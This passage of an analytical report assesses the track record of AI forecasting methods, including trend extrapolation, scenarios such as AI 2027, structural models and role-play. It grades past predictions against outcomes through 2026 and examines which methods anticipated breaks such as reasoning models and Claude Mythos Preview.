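Forecasts that were not based on a measured trend did worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. FrontierMath scores were rising fast, but he had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that nobody had solved.

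### Predictions of human-level AI

Most older AI forecasts gave a date for human-level AI without extending any measured series. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 such predictions, made since 1950, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade, which suggests that these forecasts probably owed more to habit than to evidence.

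The study's best-known finding, that experts did no better than non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. Most of the predicted dates still lay in the future, so the study couldn't measure which group was more accurate. It instead compared how the two groups' dates were spread, and found them hard to tell apart. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the column used to identify experts actually recorded something else, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column.

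Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that Russell and Norvig succeeded where these forecasts failed because they predicted performance on an accepted scale. No such scale exists for general intelligence. This limits extrapolation as much as judgment, because extrapolating a trend requires measurements of it.

### Effects outside the laboratory

Participants in the 2025 survey predicted AI's effects much less accurately than its test scores, underestimating some effects and overestimating others. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, based on December, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons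 risk to "high", and it did.

Many forecasters underestimated revenue even though they extrapolated from a trend. They multiplied current revenue by two or three, which they thought was typical growth. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Todd reports that superforecasters also underestimated revenue for 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by December, but the two passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

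Revenue can rise quickly while measured productivity barely moves. Sarma and colleagues point to a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites a later METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is probably an underestimate. The time horizon doubled several times between the two studies, so converting it directly into programmers' output would have given far too optimistic a forecast. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google suggests the same.

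METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the original trend, warned that it is unclear how the measured gains correspond to real-world impact. When METR later looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. This mildly supports applying the growth rate to other fields, but it is a reason not to assume that the horizon in one field holds in another.

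A measured level can also understate what agents can do, even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) found that agents could manage programming jobs about 20 times as long as METR's tasks suggested when the results were easy to check. Its author had expected a factor of about 4.

Cotra's ten task forecasts for 2026 show the same unevenness. She chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She scored the forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Several AI systems had got perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, which settled her easier mathematics forecast. But no AI had organised a 100-guest wedding from start to finish, and she couldn't find a clear case of one organising a child's birthday party. She estimated that milestones overall were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster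 than she had predicted. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### Did people pick the winning trends afterwards?

Moore's law and the chess forecast are famous because they worked, so a survey of famous extrapolations will make the method look more accurate than it is. The record should also include Kurzweil's 2019 figure and the extrapolation of the 3.4-month doubling time, both of which were off by factors in the hundreds.

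Contests avoid most of this problem because the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. The trend algorithm's record in the 2022 tournament covers all the resolved questions, including the ones it got wrong. Farmer and Lafond's pooled test on 53 technologies also partly reduces the problem, but people keep decades of good cost data only for technologies that have had some success.

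Choosing the growth rate after the result is known can also introduce selection bias. The headline rate in METR's 2025 paper was too slow to predict the 2026 result, while extrapolating the faster growth since 2024 came within a few hours of it. A fair score counts the headline rate as a miss and gives partial credit for the faster one. Forecasters can avoid this bias by naming the series, starting date and rate in advance, and keeping the forecast in the record whatever happens.

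### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that the number of transistors on a chip followed Moore's curve so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association adopted it in its official roadmap. Companies that made lenses, chemicals and design software could then use the forecast as a shared schedule, and each had a reason to keep pace because it expected the others to. Some of the forecast's later accuracy is therefore evidence of good coordination rather than of a trend that would have continued anyway.

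A forecast that causes its own success is still accurate, which is enough for someone who only wants to know how many transistors a chip will have. The cause matters more to anyone worried about the trend breaking. A trend that depends on a shared plan can end when the participants stop believing in the plan or can't pay for it, and the data will look smooth until then. Growth in training compute may be like this, since laboratories and investors spend more partly because scaling laws lead them to expect a return.

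The objection is weaker against the other successes. IBM's team had been building chess machines for years before Russell and Norvig's textbook came out, so the textbook can hardly have determined when Kasparov lost. Deliberate effort also doesn't guarantee that a score will meet its forecast. Epoch AI notes that developers work hard on SWE-bench Verified, and that Anthropic often lists it first when announcing a model. Some forecasters predicted a high score for that reason, but SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark in the 2025 survey on which AI did worse than the median forecast.

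## How accurate scenarios and structural models have been

Most scenario authors say they aren't predicting anything. The Government Office for Science, for example, doesn't expect any of the five scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) to describe the real future. It would therefore be unfair to judge such scenarios by counting how many came true, but a critic can still score the measurable claims and causal links in them. A critic can also ask whether the whole set was useful, either because it included something close to what happened or because it improved its readers' decisions.

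### Tests of the structural methods

Nobody appears to have tested MICMAC rankings against outcomes. A test could take a few dozen old studies from the hundreds published and check whether the variables ranked as most influential later affected the others.

Cross-impact balance has had one partial check, in climate research. In *Improving Environmental Change Research with Systematic Techniques for Qualitative Scenarios* (2012), Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied it to the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published in 2000. They found that the four main storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set contained too few futures with very carbon-intensive growth. Coal use did surge after 2000, especially in China, but they did the analysis after the surge, so it doesn't show that the method would have given a warning in 2000.

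*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) comes closer to a proper test, using a related technique. Its program starts from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, taken from a database of news events. Using rules for what each kind of event requires and changes, the program generates chains of up to five events that meet its criteria for a scenario. The resulting scenarios put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war. Three of the 15 pairs went to war by January 2026, and all three were among those five. Someone choosing five pairs at random would include all three only about 2 percent of the time.

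This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the rules and chose the countries after the wars had started. Their shipping example is also an easy test, since each set has only three outcomes: a route closes, ships divert, or both. Those outcomes cover the Suez Canal blockage of 2021 and the Red Sea diversions from December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. Still, the design counts false alarms as well as hits, and a team could repeat it with rules fixed in advance.

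### A scenario written in 2021

The best-known successful AI scenario is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracts 35 claims about the story's first three years and grades each one.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
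| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Just over half the claims were fully correct, and the share fell from 78 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the third. All the clear errors concerned things that were neither known nor widely expected in 2021. The totals are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on the exercise and relied mostly on intuition. The prediction that hype would fade in 2024 was marked as badly wrong, but one reader objected that it was exactly right. The grader praised the prediction that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024, but Collier (2026) points out in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that developers did train some.

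Kokotajlo told Collier that he predicted the size and cost of models by extending trends, using Cotra's work, and predicted the rest by asking what developers would obviously try next. They could turn a model that predicts text well into a chatbot, have the chatbot write notes to itself while it works towards an answer, and have several such models check one another's work. He concluded that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about having them work longer before answering. This is a causal argument, and the systems it describes roughly match today's reasoning models and agents.

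His political predictions were much less accurate. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet so much that liberals and conservatives would use entirely separate technology by 2026. Technology companies had seemed to lean left in moderating content, and he assumed they would continue to do so with AI. Instead, several switched sides or became more neutral. Kokotajlo also expected new chip factories too soon. He underestimated chatbot adoption, predicting hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026, but he says there are already billions.

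### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains more numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each quantitative prediction into a pace. If an event predicted for six months after publication takes nine months, progress is at 67 percent of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
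| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The revenue forecast was much more accurate than the 2025 survey's, which was about half the true combined revenue of three companies. Overall, the team estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but that figure depends on how they averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule, and weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The time horizon advanced at 104 percent of the pace of one central curve from the scenario's timeline model, but at 66 percent of the pace of the curve originally published, which contained an error. An outside review,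 *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), estimated that progress was about one month behind the scenario after six months, or at roughly 83 percent of the predicted pace.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that by August 2026 the team's estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the rise may come from the team dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench, and some predictions about compute. They judged the scenario's account of early 2026, which centres on the automation of coding, to be very accurate. The account of mid-2026 was less accurate, because China's government had not merged the country's AI projects and leading American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario predicted. The largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI.

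*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which is independent of the project, grades 53 of the scenario's predictions individually. In April 2026, 27 were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track; 4 were behind; and 22 were still emerging or untestable. That is a success rate of 51 percent across all 53 predictions, or 87 percent across the 31 with a clear status.

Graders also have to decide which event corresponds to which part of the story. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws. The tracker lists this as about a year early, because it resembles the abilities that the scenario gives a model called Agent-2 in early 2027. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a forecaster who contributed to the original timelines compares it with a passage about an earlier model in late 2025, which would make it a few months late. He also matches the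 Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic with a line about individual "AI safety sympathizers" losing their positions. That match is generous, and he admits that a story is hard to score.

The scenario's most important number is how much AI speeds up AI research, because its later events depend on that speed-up. The AI Futures Project depicted a speed-up of 1.9 times by the end of 2026. It graded this as well behind schedule in February and August, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. But METR's November assessment led the team to estimate 1.7 times. The prediction now looks close, although the two figures may not cover quite the same work and the second comes from one company.

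The time horizon that was supposed to accompany this speed-up seems to fall well short of the prediction. A central run of the timeline model had agents completing three-week tasks (about 120 working hours) 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was about one week at 50 percent reliability. If the 80 percent horizon is still about a fifth as long, as in METR's original data, it is around eight hours. A single figure for pace would hide the fact that AI is apparently accelerating research about as much as the scenario said, but with agents that can work unaided for only a fraction of the expected time.

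### Were the causal links right?

Kokotajlo wrote both scenarios by guessing each period from the one before, without an influence matrix, and *AI 2027* also drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. Their correct numbers are partly a success for extrapolation. The causal links in the scenarios are more relevant to structural mapping, and the outcomes for some of them are already known.

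| Scenario | Asserted link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Letting models write notes and call other models makes them capable agents | Correct |
| 2021 | Training on games such as Diplomacy produces those agents | Wrong: developers used mathematics, coding and web research |
| 2021 | AI persuasion and censorship split the internet | Mostly wrong |
| *AI 2027* | Training a model to code also makes it a good hacker | Correct |
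| *AI 2027* | The race leads China's government to merge its AI projects | Had not happened by August 2026 |

The evidence for the hacking link comes from Anthropic's own testers, who attributed Mythos's abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Five links are too few to give a reliable success rate, and these are ones that reviewers happened to discuss. The links about what a technology makes possible were generally more accurate than those about how societies and governments respond. In one exception, *AI 2027* expected the American military to contract directly with a leading laboratory in early 2026, and the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025.

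The graded period ends before the scenario's main break from trend, the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Good predictions about 2025 revenue are weak evidence for that part. The team still uses the pace of progress so far to adjust its forecasts, and estimates that at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027. This assumes that events will follow the scenario's order, which the mismatch between research speed and time horizon gives some reason to doubt.

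### The British scenarios at the halfway point

The original British scenarios run to 2030, so they can't be fully scored yet, but one of the five, "AI Disappoints", already looks wrong. In it, capabilities improve more slowly than many expected and investors look elsewhere. The Government Office for Science notes in its 2026 update that METR's time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and that spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

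The Government Office for Science scored each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on five uncertainties. For access to advanced AI, every score was either 1 or 5, meaning that either a few companies control the best systems or almost anyone can have them. By 2026 both were partly true. A few companies led, and freely downloadable models reached similar ability about three months later. None of the scenarios contained this combination, probably because the method built them from extreme outcomes.

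The list of uncertainties has lasted better. When officials reviewed it in 2026, they kept it almost unchanged, although they rewrote all the evidence behind it. The prediction that a few large companies would dominate advanced AI for the next few years has also held up, though they already did in 2023. The officials deliberately left out benign futures and any action by the British government, so the set of scenarios would have been incomplete even if they had predicted perfectly.

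### Older forecasts of technology and growth

Technology forecasts outside AI have longer track records. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of them correct and timely. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to long, steady trends in the cost and power of computers, which suggests that forecasters did best where they had a trend to extend. Kahn and Wiener's list came from expert judgment, not from the scenarios in the same book, so these results don't show how accurate the scenarios were.

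*The Limits to Growth* (1972) allows a more direct test of a structural model. It simulated population, industry, food, resources and pollution, with feedback among them. In the standard run, growth continues for decades, then gives way to collapse in the twenty-first century. Graham Turner (2008) compared three of the runs with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington (2021) repeated the comparison with newer data and more recent versions of the model. The closest fits were now a run with more natural resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, in which the decline is milder.

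The good fit is an achievement for a model built in the early 1970s, but the data so far mostly cover the years of growth, when a simple trend line would also have pointed upwards. Herrington notes that the runs diverge clearly only from about 2020. The model's distinctive prediction is the turning point, which fifty years of observations have not yet tested. A structural model of AI could likewise be wrong about the break it was built to predict, even if it matched every measurement up to that point.

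### Role-play and real conflicts

The strongest experimental evidence for any structural method concerns role-play. Kesten Green (2002) disguised six real conflicts, such as a pay dispute involving nurses. Some participants read a description and predicted what the parties would decide. Others played the people involved and negotiated, and Green counted their decision as the forecast. He also asked game theorists for predictions.

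| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |

Most of the role-players were students, so expertise doesn't explain the result. Green and Scott Armstrong (2011) later tested whether it was enough to think carefully about each party's point of view. On nine conflicts, people who did this were right 31 to 33 percent of the time, barely better than the 28 percent expected from guessing, while role-play was right 60 percent of the time. The benefit of role-play seems to come from the interaction between the players. This is a reason to doubt MACTOR's forecasts, since the method includes no such interaction, though nobody has tested it in this way.

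The result applies only partly to games about an AI race. Green's conflicts had a few parties, a short list of possible decisions and a known outcome. An AI game covers a decade, and its designers have to invent the technology and most of the rules. The experiments give more support for using role-play to predict something narrow, such as how a government would respond to the theft of an AI model, than to predict the whole course of AI development. Much of the evidence also comes from Green and Armstrong, who advocate the method, so replications by sceptics would help.

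### Solar power: structural models against a trend

Energy research provides the closest direct comparison between structural models and extrapolation. Large models of the economy, energy and climate use technologies' costs, energy demand and assumed limits on growth to calculate how those technologies will spread. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way, Matthew Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from such models of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year.

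Over ten years, costs would drop by 23 percent at the average projected rate and by 80 percent at the real rate. Way and colleagues report that extrapolating past trends did consistently better. They blame assumptions in the models, such as minimum costs and limits on how fast solar power could grow. Each assumption had a causal rationale, but together they led the models to project the end of a trend that continued. The modellers could reply that they were exploring scenarios, not forecasting, but governments used the results to judge what climate policy would cost.

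Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) compared statistical forecasts with experts' estimates for six energy technologies. The statistical methods extended past cost trends over time or with growing production. The researchers made each statistical forecast using only data from before a chosen date, then checked it against costs in 2019. The statistical ranges were much more likely than the experts' ranges to contain the true cost. Yet almost every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suspect this happened because policies and markets had changed the energy sector.

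These findings probably carry over best to AI quantities with long records, such as training compute and the price of computation, where similar mistakes have already occurred. The Centre for Future Generations assumed limits that kept compute growth below its trend in all its scenarios, and the AI Futures Project's August model treated November's speed-up of 1.7 as very unlikely. But causal assumptions in AI can also err in the other direction, as with the predicted three-week time horizon. Solar power has no feedback loop in which the technology helps design better versions of itself, so the energy record provides little evidence about whether such a loop will accelerate a trend in AI.

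The experts' poor performance is a reason to doubt MICMAC and cross-impact balance, which depend on expert scores. This evidence isn't decisive, because Meng's experts estimated future costs, whereas experts in a structural exercise judge which variables affect which others. People may be better at the second task, but testing that would require comparing their scores with measured influences.

### Why detailed stories feel probable

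Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true in full. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, the chance of all ten is 11 percent. Readers often find the more detailed story more likely, because the details supply reasons for the ending. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group for the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average answer was 0.14 percent in the first group and 0.47 percent in the second, although the combined event can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

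Working through several scenarios can have a similar effect. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts considered different futures for countries such as Canada, then gave the alternatives probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent. This error was largest among the open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, because they could find something plausible in every story.

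Kokotajlo accepts that a complete story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. He told Collier that writing a story still helps, because the writer may find a gap in a future that had seemed plausible, or find that each step towards a strange future makes sense. Writing can also raise new questions. He says he didn't think to ask how chatbots would come to understand their own place in the world until he reached that part.

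Sarma and colleagues give the other common reply, that scenarios are for preparation. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because the consequences would be large. This is a good reason to write the scenario, and it answers the objection about detail as long as readers prepare for the general danger rather than the exact plot. But it doesn't help a government with a limited budget choose which of five dangers to prepare for.

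### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Scenarios meant to prepare people should be judged by whether those who use them make better decisions. The usual example is Shell, whose managers had already worked through a scenario of disrupted oil supplies when the 1973 embargo began. This is a single case, and people remember it because it turned out well.

Experiments give limited support to the idea that scenarios improve judgment. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that scenarios led business students to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps people who are overconfident, as most are. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that management students who went through a scenario exercise were less swayed by how a problem was worded. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) saw some signs of better financial results among British firms that used scenarios, but well-run firms may be more likely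 to use them. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether scenario planning counters tunnel vision and similar biases.

There is evidence that people use AI scenarios, but not that the scenarios help them. The Government Office for Science says that departments across the British government have tested policies against its 2023 scenarios and regularly ask for them. Officials could test whether the scenarios help by giving the new set to only some policy teams, then comparing how often each group had to rewrite its plans by 2030.

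## What each method said before major breaks in AI

Most AI forecasts with a known outcome cover periods without a major break, so a method can have a good average record and still be useless before a break. Six cases allow a more direct test. The criteria for each are whether anyone predicted the break, how early, how specifically and with how many false alarms. Only documents dated before the event count. Where no forecast is known, someone may still have made one that went unnoticed.

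### The deep-learning turn of 2012

In autumn 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a yearly image-labeling contest. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The winners of the previous two contests had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 percent. AlexNet was about 3.4 years ahead of a linear trend through those two results, and nearly five years ahead of an exponential one. Both estimates are unreliable because they are based on only two earlier results.

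There was no sign of the jump in the contest scores, but there was one in a related contest. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had used a similar network to recognise traffic signs. It got 99.5 percent right, while people averaged 98.8. They ran it on graphics chips, which were becoming cheap enough to train much larger networks. Someone who followed both developments could have expected neural networks to overtake other methods of image recognition, much as someone could have expected the ballistic missile from the speed of rockets. No one is known to have published such an extrapolation.

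The best-known causal argument came five years earlier. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007), Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun argued that the popular methods of the day, which had only one or two layers of processing, would need impractically many components for tasks as complex as vision, and that networks with many layers would avoid this problem. They identified the right technology and gave a reason for its success, but didn't predict when the break would come or how large it would be. They were also arguing for their own line of research, as other groups were for theirs, so a fair assessment of causal arguments would include all the rival methods whose advocates expected a breakthrough that never came. No known scenario or influence map identified the break in advance.

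### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, released four months earlier. Epoch AI later fitted curves to four measures and found both kinds of break, a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast, on three of them.

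The obvious trends were of little use beforehand. METR didn't publish its time-horizon series until March 2025. Scaling laws related a model's error to the computation used to train it, but not to the computation it used to answer a question. Andy Jones had measured how far one kind of computation can replace the other in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using programs that play the game Hex. A program trained with ten times the computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation during play.

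Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied that result to language models in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He reasoned that if a model could make good use of 10,000 times more computation while working on a problem, the gain might equal that from a thousandfold increase in training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He identified the break and roughly estimated its size three months before o1 was released, but he didn't predict a date, and he may have known what his former colleagues were working on.

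In a 2021 story published 37 months before o1, Daniel Kokotajlo anticipated models that reason in written notes. He got the mechanism right and the period roughly right. He didn't estimate how much better the models would become, and only about half of the story's graded claims were fully correct. Still, no other forecast in the six cases named a technical break so clearly so far ahead, and he reached it through causal reasoning about what developers would try next.

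### The plateau that did not arrive

Both methods led to false alarms about a stall in deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a causal argument for one in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022. He argued that neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable at handling abstract symbols, so more data and computation would not fix their errors, and developers would have to combine them with symbolic programs. ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

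Marcus gave no date or measure, so his claim can't be refuted outright. He can also point out that today's agents write and run conventional programs, which is fairly close to the combination he recommended. But AI did not stay about as capable as it was in 2022, and anyone who read the title as a forecast that it would was poorly prepared.

In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), Neil Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald and colleagues extrapolated from the relation between computation and error in image recognition. If past gains continued, error on ImageNet would fall to 5 percent by 2025, but they estimated that training such a system would cost about $100 billion. They expected progress to slow unless researchers found much more efficient methods. Their estimate may well have been right for ImageNet, where gains did slow, but developers never had to spend that much because software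 became more efficient and they turned to other tasks.

Reports of a plateau returned in November 2024, when Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Sutskever was talking about only one input to AI progress, and progress overall continued. Within six weeks, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2 percent on FrontierMath, where the previous best was about 2 percent.

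A year later the idea still had support among specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts to assign probabilities to three scenarios for 2030. On average they gave 28 percent to slow progress, with few improvements on the AI of the day, and 23 percent to rapid progress. The outcome will be known only in 2030, and a probability of 28 percent is not a false alarm. But when the experts answered, agents could already complete, half the time, tasks that take people about two hours, and by November 2026 METR's estimate of that task length had risen to about a working week. AI would have to get worse for the slow scenario to describe 2030.

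### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations because the model was so good at breaking into software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend line to scores since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

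Nearly all of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw. In one simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Some early testers saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5, partly because they had an earlier version of Mythos and models already scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

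The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had given the participants up to $100 million of free use, so they were searching much harder than before. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The increase in discoveries may therefore be due as much to Anthropic's funding of the search as to a better model.

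An official trend was available beforehand. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* recounts that the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over the five months to April, the first rate implies growth of about 50 percent and the second a little more than a doubling. Mythos and GPT-5.5 went well past both. The trend was right about the direction, and the February revision gave two months' useful warning that growth was speeding up, but both rates were too low. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* mentions another clue from February, a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6.

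Whether Mythos broke a trend depends on which trend one extrapolates. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos is about what one would expect given its larger size and the time that had passed, and that the real break was that developers could increase model size again. If so, forecasters needed to extrapolate model size, which outsiders couldn't see until the launch.

A year before Mythos, the scenario *AI 2027* had correctly linked AI's coding ability to its hacking ability, though people grading its predictions disagree about which of its dates Mythos matches. Official assessments were slower. According to *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical, and only the 2026 edition discussed real incidents.

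### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

Mythos alarmed governments as well as security specialists, and the alarm in Washington helped lead to the only one of these breaks that a state caused. Early in June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for testing advanced models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July.

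The change in policy lasted beyond those nineteen days. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials completed the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice, although nobody outside it could say which models it covered.

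Extrapolation wrongly predicted that the administration would stay hands-off on AI. The administration had cancelled its predecessor's reporting rules within hours of taking office, and sixteen months later, on 7 May, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) still described its approach as hands-off.

People who watched the actors did a little better. Insurance Journal reported on 20 May that the White House had been weighing rules on new releases since early in the month. This was a sign that the government might act, though it suggested general rules rather than an order against one company. After the executive order, forecasts depended on whether analysts studied its text or the administration that issued it. On 5 June, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticised the order for making nothing mandatory. Just Security's *AI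 ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argued on 8 June that the administration governs through broad executive discretion and goes around ordinary rules, as it did four days later.

In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), one analyst recalls going further when Trump signed the order, arguing that the voluntary programme was really compulsory licensing. He wrote this two weeks after the withdrawal, so it is weaker evidence than the original warning would be. Even if his recollection is accurate, the warning gave a lead time of only days.

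Two longer narratives predicted that the US government would intervene. Aschenbrenner, writing 24 months before the intervention, expected some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027*, published 14 months before it, has the White House tighten its control over the leading lab in early 2027, after Chinese spies steal a model. Both correctly predicted that capable AI would become a security matter, but they put the intervention later than it came, and neither described the government pulling a product that the public was already using.

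No MACTOR study or other formal map of the actors is known to have covered the case. One drawn up that spring could have included the Commerce Department's power over exports and the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to blacklist. Those two entries would have made Anthropic a plausible first target. But they are easy to choose in hindsight, and an analyst in April would have had dozens of other powers and quarrels to score.

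### The proofs of autumn 2026

The most surprising technical break came three months later, on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The solution shows that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked it as by a significant margin the most important AI proof up to then.

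OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) followed, along with a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent checkers had accepted it and two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI three days after Alpöge's release. Four results of this rank in eleven weeks look like a lasting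 increase in the pace of progress.

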